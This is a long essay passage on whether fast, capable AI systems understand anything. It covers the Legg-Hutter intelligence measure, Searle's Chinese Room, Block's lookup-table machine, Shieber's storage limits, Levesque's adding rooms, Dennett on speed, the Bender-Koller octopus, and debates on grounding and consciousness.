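π is the agent and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so success in a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as equal success in a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations that fit the evidence.

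Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, since it can make some progress in many environments.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, time matters only as a number of turns. In one of their examples, the right action on turn k earns a reward of 2^(−k), so half of the possible reward is available on the first turn. An agent that takes ten turns to spot the pattern can collect less than a thousandth of the total afterwards. But the environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a century before every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Vinge's dog would therefore not score higher if its mind ran faster. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that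 no computer could run.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if such limits are unavoidable, a definition doesn't need to mention them, and if someone found a way round them, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent for using so much computation. Others disagree, and Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, which requires the best use of limited resources, "including time". His requirement makes sense when the environment keeps changing while a system computes. A driverless car, for example, has to decide to brake in time to avoid a crash.

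The formula is also hard to use because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging a system by its decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity. Still, the formula defines a very general kind of ability without referring to clock time.

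### Speed as one ability in ten

Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* takes a more practical approach. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, groups them into ten abilities and gives each ability ten points out of 100. Speed is one of the ten. These were the scores in October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
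| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score more than doubled and the reasoning score rose from zero to seven, but the speed score stayed at three. Both models earned one point each for fast reading, writing and arithmetic, and none on the other seven speed tests, which include reacting to a signal, comparing images and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 couldn't do most of these, and GPT-5 was slow with images and sound. GPT-5 therefore scored low on speed even though it wrote far faster than any typist. These scores are from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.

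Adding a speed score to the scores for other abilities can hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage earns nine points for the pair, so its speed compensates for its inability to retain anything. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about their total score and recommend publishing the scores for every ability.

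Even the profile doesn't completely separate speed from other abilities. Six of the ten points for memory retrieval go to fluency, which includes how quickly a system comes up with ideas. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which still uses the 2025 scores, first treats speed as a separate ability and then includes it in a broader "fluid" component.

Developers and researchers usually report speed and depth of understanding separately, using tokens per second for speed and test scores for understanding. Fable 5.2's fast mode shows why, since customers pay for quicker output and not for a better grasp of the subject. Completion times reflect both, because a model that understands a job better makes fewer false starts and can finish first even if it writes more slowly.

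## Could a machine get everything right and understand nothing?

Test scores and completion times measure only a system's outward performance. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each imagined a machine that gives excellent answers and, in their view, understands nothing. If such a machine is possible, then even if an AI system outdid people at every task, we couldn't tell from its performance whether it understood anything.

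### The Chinese Room

Searle aimed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it. Such a program could still answer that he didn't, because it contained an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters held that the program literally understood the story.

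Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives two more batches, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't know that any of the writing is about a hamburger.

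The philosopher Daniel Dennett published at least seven criticisms of this argument. In one of them, Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes it as Searle later condensed it. In paraphrase, the premises are:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they work on symbols by shape alone.
2. Formal rules (syntax) are not the same as meaning (semantics), and are not enough to produce it.
3. Minds have contents that mean something.

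Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself to have a mind. The Chinese room thought experiment supports the second premise. In it, Searle has all the rules a programmer could give him, but the symbols still mean nothing to him, and a computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought the brain's biology gives it the power to produce intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about a hamburger. Other materials, he allowed, might have the same power. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he thought a programmed computer had zero understanding. If he is right, a program could run every port in the world faster than any harbour master without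 understanding anything about ships.

### Could the whole room understand?

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place. In the room he is like a computer's processor, which only carries out instructions. The system also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the notes, and the understanding may belong to all of it together. The Stockholm café as a whole also understood eggs, but only because its baristas did. Nobody in the room understands Chinese, so the systems reply is right only if the whole system can understand Chinese when none of its parts do.

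Searle answered by imagining that he had memorised the rules and the symbols, did the calculations in his head and worked outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him and he would still understand no Chinese, so he concludes that the system wouldn't either.

That last step is doubtful. When a laptop emulates an old games console, the emulated console can run out of memory while the laptop still has plenty. So one system can contain another with different properties, and a man who had memorised the rules might contain a system that understood Chinese even though he didn't. Searle found this absurd. He wrote that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that our stomachs understand, because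 at some level of description a stomach processes information too.

Searle and Dennett argued about this in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Searle had mocked the idea that a man and some bits of paper could understand what the man alone did not. Dennett suggested picturing him with the whole Library of Congress and its staff, which is a fairer comparison for a program of the necessary size. He also pointed out that a person can enjoy a pizza even though no part of the person does. Searle replied that the distinction between a system and its parts was valid but irrelevant, because the library, like the man, has no way to attach meanings to the symbols.

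This is a better answer than the one about memorising, and it moves the dispute to what gives a symbol its meaning. Searle thinks meaning requires the causal powers of a brain. On a model-based account, the rules might be enough if they included a model of how orders, meals and payments depend on one another, and that model guided the answers. The room can't settle the matter, because Searle tells readers that the man doesn't understand but says almost nothing about what the rules contain.

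### Aunt Bertha's conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block discussed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard that needs no judge, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type.

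Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies consistent, they copy what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine picks a sequence that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine picks a sequence that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and it can continue this way for an hour. The machine meets the stricter standard, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It works like LOOK-UP, the program that predicted falls from a table, except that its table has no gaps.

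Block's machine makes a stronger case than Searle's room against judging by behaviour alone. The systems reply doesn't work against it, because the whole system only searches a list and copies out a line. Block was one of the first to press that reply against Searle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Cleverer questions wouldn't expose the machine either, since it has a sensible reply to all of them. Block's conclusion is also more modest than Searle's, whose argument applies to every program. Block allows that a computer with the right internal processes could be intelligent.

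Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters do all the chess thinking. Block thought the machine's main defect was its elementary information processing, rather than its reliance on other people's thinking. Even if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, he argued, the machine would process information in the same way and be just as unintelligent. He admitted that he couldn't say precisely what richer processing would consist of.

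*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's talk, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. For example, a table finished last year would have trouble with questions about today's news. Block replied that the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for 25 years. A castaway couldn't manage a shipping company, but Block extended his argument to machines that also act. A robot's table could list every possible sequence of signals from its sensors, and the number of sequences is finite if the sensors have limited resolution.

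### More entries than atoms

No one could build Block's table. The 26 letters and a space can form 27^1000, or about 10^1431, different texts of 1,000 characters (about 200 words), while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

A fair count has to be lower, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish that Block's programmers would leave out. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses an estimate that each character of English carries only about one bit of information, because English is so predictable. That leaves about 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible texts. Block also pointed out that the machine could store its conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the other person might say. If that person writes half of the characters, the tree has about 2^500, or 10^150, branches, which is still about 10^70 for every atom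 in the observable universe.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover if physics were extremely generous. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. The limit is then

longest conversation in seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7.

In his most generous case, every cube of space with sides of about 10^−35 metres stores one bit. He then considered more realistic machines:

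| Size and storage of the machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, one bit in every tiny cube, instant retrieval | 37 seconds |
| Same density, but only storage from which light could arrive in time | 27 seconds |
| Same density, the size of the Earth | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The limits are close together because each extra second of talk makes the table about 100,000 times larger. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

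The formula also gives a rough limit for language models. A model with 100 billion settings of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, enough for a complete lookup table for conversations of 2.4 seconds, or eight words. If such a model converses sensibly for longer, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

### Adding by the book

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a 2009 conference paper, the computer scientist Hector Levesque considered what a machine might be doing if it gets everything right without understanding. He replaced the Chinese in the Chinese room thought experiment with arithmetic, where we know what a rule book would contain. In his summation room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers from people outside, who expect the total back.

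With Book A, the person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, the subsection for the third and so on, until the entry for the twentieth number gives the total. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person isn't adding. But each of the twenty numbers has 10^10 possible values, so Book A needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. If a shorter book had 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could then store, the chance of finding a random list in it would be only one in 10^180.

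Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has a 10-by-10 table of two-digit answers and instructions for working through the list column by column from the right. The person sums the digits in each column using only a series of lookups in the table. If the last column comes to 97, for example, the person writes down 7 and carries 9 to the next column. Levesque says that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add.

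He puts Book C between these. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes an enormous but physically possible 10^20 entries. The person adds the numbers to a running total one at a time, using the device as Book B uses its small table. Levesque counts this as adding too, because the method breaks a long problem into parts and works for a list of any length. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could look up the answer with one query and wouldn't be adding. A right answer is therefore good evidence of a real method only if the task has too many possible inputs for a table.

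Levesque goes too far when he infers that nobody could memorise a workable rule book for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese, since conversation is far more complicated than sums. As he notes, a person who uses Book B may never have heard of addition, and the book could use unfamiliar squiggles in place of digits. That person could produce any total but might not know how many chairs to put out for two groups of guests. Someone who had memorised the Chinese rules could likewise carry out a method that kept track of hamburgers without knowing that it involved food. Levesque gives a good reason to think that the method must be a real one, but the person carrying it out may not understand what it is about. The systems reply needs only the method to be real, because it credits the whole system with the understanding.

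### What a conversation can prove

A judge sees only a sample of a machine's answers, and a machine that typed at random could in principle pass by luck. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) addresses this with a tool from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a questioner who can't check a claim directly puts unpredictable questions to whoever is making it. Any one correct answer might be a lucky guess, but the chance that all of them are shrinks rapidly as the number of questions grows. Suppose a machine gives sensible answers to 75 of 100 randomly chosen questions. If it could handle no more than half of all possible questions, the chance of it doing this well would be less than one in 500. For 225 out of 300, the chance would be less than one in a hundred million.

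The sample is evidence of a general ability, and the limits on storage show that a complete table can't be the source of that ability. Anything that fits in a real room and converses well for an hour has to use regularities in language and in what people talk about. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), contrasting a program that stays compact with a table that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He was reluctant to say that compactness is what makes something a mind.

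Time matters as well as memory. Given enough time, a short program can work through an enormous number of possibilities, so a quick answer is better evidence of a good method than a slow one. But a faster machine can do more trial and error in the same few seconds, so its quick answers are weaker evidence of one.

All this concerns machines that somebody could build, so it doesn't refute Block's point about the concept of intelligence. He had anticipated the objection about size, and replied that behaviourists were defining intelligence and that a single logically possible counterexample refutes a definition. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, and claims only to have shown that Block's argument doesn't discredit the Turing test in practice. Dennett preferred to amend the definition so that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered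 that this amendment already sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, and that he had been arguing for such a condition.

The size argument also rules out only a complete table. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires the imaginary program to be exhaustive and not depend on some vague set of tricks, but a real system may well depend on tricks. Block himself suggested a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and some devices like ELIZA's, which might do as well as an ordinary person who was getting bored. Language models mix sound methods, shortcuts and memorised text, so they could share some of that hybrid's weaknesses. A table can also be small if the test is known in advance. The answers to a leaked 10,000-question exam would fit easily on a phone.

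### Fast enough for the world

A machine with a sound method may still be too slow to use it. Dennett wrote in *Fast Thinking* that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. If the fast machine needs half a second to decide to brake, the slow one needs almost six days. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. Dennett thought we could call the fast machine a mind for that reason, and deny that the slow one is.

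He meant speed relative to events. If everything that mattered in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He denied that intelligence emerges mysteriously above some critical speed. His argument makes speed necessary for intelligent control but not sufficient, because both of his machines already have the right program, and a fast machine with the wrong one would still make mistakes.

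The argument is more convincing about control than about understanding. If someone asked the beer-can machine why an engine with a stuck thermostat overheats, and waited long enough, its answer would be as good as its twin's. The two machines contain the same model of engines, so on a model-based account they understand engines equally well. On an ability-based account, the difference in speed matters only if the ability has a deadline, as avoiding a collision does and diagnosing a fault in a parked car usually doesn't.

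If machines come to set the pace of an activity, such as trading shares or defending a computer network, the people in charge will be slow by comparison, like the beer-can machine. They might understand the activity better than the machines do and still be unable to control it.

Dennett also speculated that electronic computers might never be fast enough to match the brain's control of a body. He was prepared to bet that anything moving about with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, was controlled by an organic brain. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. Single AI chips now reach 10^15 operations a second, although a chip's operations are hard to compare with a brain's. Electronic computers also drive taxis through city traffic. C-3PO's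 range of abilities may take much more than that, but raw speed seems less of an obstacle than it did in 1987.

Searle thought that control was irrelevant to whether a machine understands. In a manuscript that Dennett quotes, he wrote that a robot that functioned successfully in the world "might be a total zombie", meaning it might have no mental states at all. In the 1982 exchange he had already granted that a robot run by beer cans could, in principle, behave exactly like a person. He compared this to a steam locomotive and an electric one, which can pull the same train at the same speed by different means.

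Dennett objected that if perfect control of behaviour is no evidence of a mind, nobody can detect understanding in anyone else. The brains of left-handed people might only imitate the brains of people with minds, and asking left-handers wouldn't help. He concluded that Searle's real subject was consciousness. Searle rejected this in a later exchange in The New York Review of Books. He insisted that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, and said Dennett had assumed that anything that behaves as if it has mental states must have them.

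If the worry is what a fast and powerful machine might do, this dispute matters less than it seems. By Searle's own account, the zombie would run a port exactly as a person with full understanding would, noticing the same dangers and making the same plans. A machine that did not grasp how tides, cargo and crews affect one another would lack understanding in a different sense, and would eventually show this by running the port badly.

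### The luminous room

The man in the Chinese Room works extremely slowly, and this may distort our judgement of what the room could do. In January 1990, *Scientific American* published an article by Searle with a response by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Churchlands imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that light must be something else.

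The critic is wrong, because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. If it goes up and down once a second, the waves vibrate far too slowly to see, since visible light vibrates at least 400 trillion times a second. They are also much too weak to notice. The Churchlands thought the Chinese Room might seem empty of meaning for a similar reason, and that Searle couldn't rule this out just by looking.

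A language model with 100 billion settings needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A man doing one of these every second, without sleep, would take more than 6,000 years to produce that token. We have no experience of anything on this scale and are probably picturing a man with a few sheets of paper, so our sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese is weak evidence.

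But the analogy doesn't show that the room understands. Physicists have much independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, and no theory of how symbols get their meaning has comparable support. Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while formal symbols have none of their own. That is true of a program that isn't running, but a running program has physical effects, as Dennett had pointed out in 1982, and can control an oil refinery.

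Speed also has different effects in the two rooms. Moving the magnet fast enough would make it produce visible light instead of invisible waves. Speeding up the man in the Chinese Room would change what the room could control, and perhaps how it seemed to us, but he would still follow the same steps, like Vinge's fast dog. If his rules contained no model of restaurants, following them faster would not add one.

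## Does understanding need a body, a history or conscious experience?

Suppose the rule book in the Chinese Room did contain a good model of restaurants. Some philosophers and linguists would still deny that the room understood restaurants, because it had never had contact with one or had never felt hungry. If human-level understanding requires a body, the right history or conscious experience, and AI systems by nature lack what is required, they will never have human-level understanding, however fast and powerful they become. The answer to the main question would then be yes by definition.

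Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms can't truly act or think, even inside robots, though he allows that they may beat people at particular tasks. Living things, he says, build and repair their own bodies, and this gives them the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to them. Even a bacterium swimming towards food is pursuing that goal. In his view, an algorithm gets its goals from people and runs on hardware that engineers deliberately keep separate from the software. It also works in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined.

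Part of this is a definition of acting, and part is a forecast. If only a self-made body can act, then Mona doesn't act when it orders eggs, but the eggs are still delivered. The forecast is that algorithms won't be able to handle ambiguous situations or use common sense, and that can be tested. Mona's job is full of ill-defined problems, and it handles some of them well. It also isn't clear why goals have to come from within. An accountant may understand her accounts perfectly even though her employer decides which ones she works on.

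### The octopus on the cable

A narrower worry is how words connect to things. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go round in circles, because every definition leads only to more characters. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that language models can't learn meaning from form alone, where form is the visible or audible side of language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. For example, "Open the window" is paired with wanting a certain window open. To understand someone is to work out i from e. Intents are about things outside language, so a text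 contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of expressions can reveal the intents.

In their example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

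The octopus manages small talk, because its replies only have to be friendly and consistent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes a person meant it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has grabbed. The octopus can't help, and if A survived, she would realize that she wasn't talking to B. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

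Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would not grasp meaning and that its replies would eventually go wrong. The prediction about replies has held up poorly, since today's chatbots can easily discuss bears and sticks. They expected failure because people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a general method can produce responses without memorising them all, as Levesque's pamphlet on addition showed.

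Text also contains more of the world's structure than the octopus story suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe an experiment on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Researchers gave it examples that matched the names of reddish colours with the three numbers that produce them on a screen. From these it could work out the numbers for blues. The researchers also rotated the whole colour space to check whether the model had just memorised which numbers go with which names. GPT-3 had picked up how colours relate to one another without ever seeing them.

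The small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves is an even clearer example. It built a working model of the board from form alone, without ever being shown the board. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered that activity to "flip" a disc, the network's next move fitted the altered board, according to Millière and Buckner.

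Othello is a tiny world, fully determined by the list of moves, so this doesn't show that text is enough to learn about coconuts. Structure alone also may not determine what a representation is about, because different sets of things can have the same pattern of relations. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what kind of world produced its texts, much as scientists infer things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that models do this explicitly. Still, if understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, Bender and Koller's claim that form can't teach it even in principle is too strong.

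### Borrowed names

Bender and Koller also point out that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this test is too strict. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, yet they can ask questions and write sentences about them. Saul Kripke, whose work on names they draw on, argued that a person who is completely wrong about who Kurt Gödel was can still use "Gödel" to refer to him.

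On Kripke's account, a name starts with something like a baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker. "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon today because we learned the name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to people who met him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model could inherit such chains from human text, as long as it counts as part of our linguistic community.

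Kripke thought that each new speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. The main difficulty, according to Millière and Buckner, is that it isn't clear a model can intend anything. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because engineers build it to continue past patterns of use, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough. But models also seem able to name new things. If a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names part of it, there is no earlier chain of use to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest crediting models with intentions if that gives the most workable explanation of what they do.

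Even if the reply succeeds and a model's words do refer to real things, that shows very little about whether the model understands them. A person who is wrong about everything Gödel did can still refer to him, but would be no help with his theorems. Inherited reference answers the complaint that a model's words are about nothing, but a model could refer to ports in this way and still understand very little about them.

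### Grief, love and the feeling of insight

Knowing the facts may not be enough to understand some subjects. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't had the experiences that go with the word. Grief may be similar, if understanding a grieving person means putting yourself in their place and you can't do that without knowing how grief feels.

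Experience might matter for less emotional subjects too. You can know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still learn something from seeing them represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Some philosophers think that imagining things this way gives a deeper or different kind of understanding, which a system without consciousness could never have.

One reply is that feeling you understand something is an unreliable guide to whether you do. Many people feel they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to draw one. This is a good reason not to treat the feeling of insight as understanding, but it doesn't address grief, where the relevant experience is the grief itself rather than a feeling of insight.

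Chen and colleagues offer the better answer that understanding love consists in having a good internal model of it, even though people may be able to build that model only by being in love. A machine might then build a similar model in another way, for example from the letters, diaries and novels of millions of people who have been in love or lost someone. Nobody knows how similar that model could be to a person's, and there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

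This could matter for a system that directs people's work. If a barista's father dies, her manager has to judge how much time off she needs, what to say to her and when to stop asking how she is. A manager can get all of this right without ever having grieved, and having grieved doesn't prevent serious mistakes. The barista may still care whether the kind words come from a person, since people value empathetic words less once they know that an AI wrote them.

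### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever think these debates should start instead from an ordinary observation, such as that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that answering a question requires knowing what the words mean, which requires beliefs, and that doing so on purpose requires something like goals. On their view, the observation therefore implies that ChatGPT has a whole mind. In a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes, they call ChatGPT a cognitive agent "on par with humans".

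Sceptics argue that ChatGPT doesn't understand because it fails to meet some condition for understanding, such as grounding. Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction, arguing that ChatGPT clearly does understand, so if understanding requires grounding, ChatGPT must have it. They are far more confident that ChatGPT can talk about Paris than in any theory of how words get their meaning, and they think billions of real conversations should outweigh a few people's reactions to a thought experiment about an octopus.

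Cappelen and Dever are right that describing a model's machinery doesn't settle whether it understands. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment suspended in oil, and the same goes for calling a model "just autocomplete". Their appeal to billions of conversations is weaker, because a large number of observers doesn't help if they all share the same bias. Billions of people have seen the Sun appear to go round the Earth, too. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind behind simple tricks with words. Cappelen and Dever answer that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA and doesn't with ChatGPT, but a better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

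Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, the main question stays open. They warn against treating mistakes as proof that there is no mind, because children often make things up and obviously have minds. For the same reason, having a mind doesn't guarantee a good grasp of catering, and Mona might have a mind but poor beliefs about eggs.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They collect the conditions that existing theories place on mental representation. For instance, an internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does and mirror the structure of what it represents. They find strong evidence that language models meet these conditions, but think it is undecided whether models also have beliefs and desires. Agents that write software make plans, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, which looks like pursuing a goal. But users set those goals,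 many sessions start with no memory of the last one, and a change in the prompt can change the behaviour. For a model-based account of understanding, the finding about representations matters more than the question of beliefs and desires.

### What a camera changes

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn from form alone. They accepted that photographs or records of successful conversations might teach a model some meaning. Many leading models now learn from pictures as well as text, and their developers train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore say that even if the sceptics win this argument, the win could achieve little, because it would apply only to a kind of system that developers have moved beyond.

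In a model that handles both text and images, a picture of a cat and the word "cat" are represented in the same internal space. Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robot arm, which could find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up. Tools give AI another kind of contact with the world, because an agent today can write a program, run it and read the result. Bender and Koller imagined a model without this contact, which had read every Java program on the website GitHub but had never seen one run, and argued that it couldn't know what the programs did.

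Contact with the world can make a practical difference. A photograph of the street would have helped Mona with its sketch for the police. Cappelen and Dever argue that one source of evidence can be enough, because you can settle doubts about one report by asking for another. Mona could have asked a barista to describe the street, but a barista may not think to mention a drain or a lamp post that a camera would record.

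But sensors don't guarantee understanding. Waymo's cars have many sensors and still drove into closed lanes. Millière and Buckner describe Mollo and Millière's argument that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. In their view, what matters is a training history that rewards a system for representing the world accurately, for example when human raters prefer accurate answers.

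How people learn is a poor guide to what every learner needs. Bender and Koller cite evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Children seem to need someone who looks at the same things and talks about them. Language models learned German without that, though from far more words than any child hears.

### A system that lacks only one thing

One way to judge a proposed requirement is to imagine two systems that differ only in whether they meet it, and ask whether they would act differently.

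Lack of contact with the world matters when it causes mistakes, as it often does. Bender and Koller's octopus fails when the bear arrives, and Mona's sketch was a guess. Tests can reveal mistakes like these. If a system that had only read text handled every new situation as well as one with cameras and hands, it would be hard to say what it had failed to understand.

A system's history, by contrast, affects its behaviour only by changing the system itself. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar in every relevant way that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Someone who thinks understanding requires the right history may say that the system understands only the first Alex, yet it would give both women the same, equally good advice. History does change models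 that are trained repeatedly on their own output. They lose information about the original data, and their answers get worse.

Conscious experience is the hardest case, because we can't be sure that the imagined pair is possible. Searle thought that a "zombie" without conscious experience could behave exactly like a person. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that anything with an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's can sustain a conscious mind, whatever its inner workings. If he is right, nobody could remove the experience and keep all the behaviour. On either view, a lack of experience would not make a machine that matched people at every task any worse at control.

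Conscious experience may matter a lot for how we should treat such a machine. Freire and colleagues distinguish the capacity to plan and act from the capacity to feel, and note that a system can plan and act without having any welfare to protect. Whether Andon Labs wronged Mona by replacing its language model depends partly on whether Mona feels anything, but its ability to run a café depends on what it does with the orders, the staff and the oven. Its owners might still refuse to leave it in charge because they believed it felt nothing. It would then control less than an equally capable person, even if it would have made the same decisions.

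## How far can speed and search replace understanding?

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while a human player examines a few at most. Deep Blue listed its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on, and used a formula to score the position at the end of each line. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would always pick its best move.

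The formula contained some knowledge of chess, because grandmasters had helped choose what it measured, such as the safety of the king. This knowledge was crude compared with Kasparov's, but speed made up for that. Brute-force search, which looks for an answer by trying very many possibilities, might let fast systems do without understanding in other fields too. How far it can go depends on how quickly the possibilities multiply and whether the system can recognise a good answer.

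### Fewer positions, better chess

Twenty years later, AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Stockfish, a champion chess program that searched much as Deep Blue had. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, 875 times as many.

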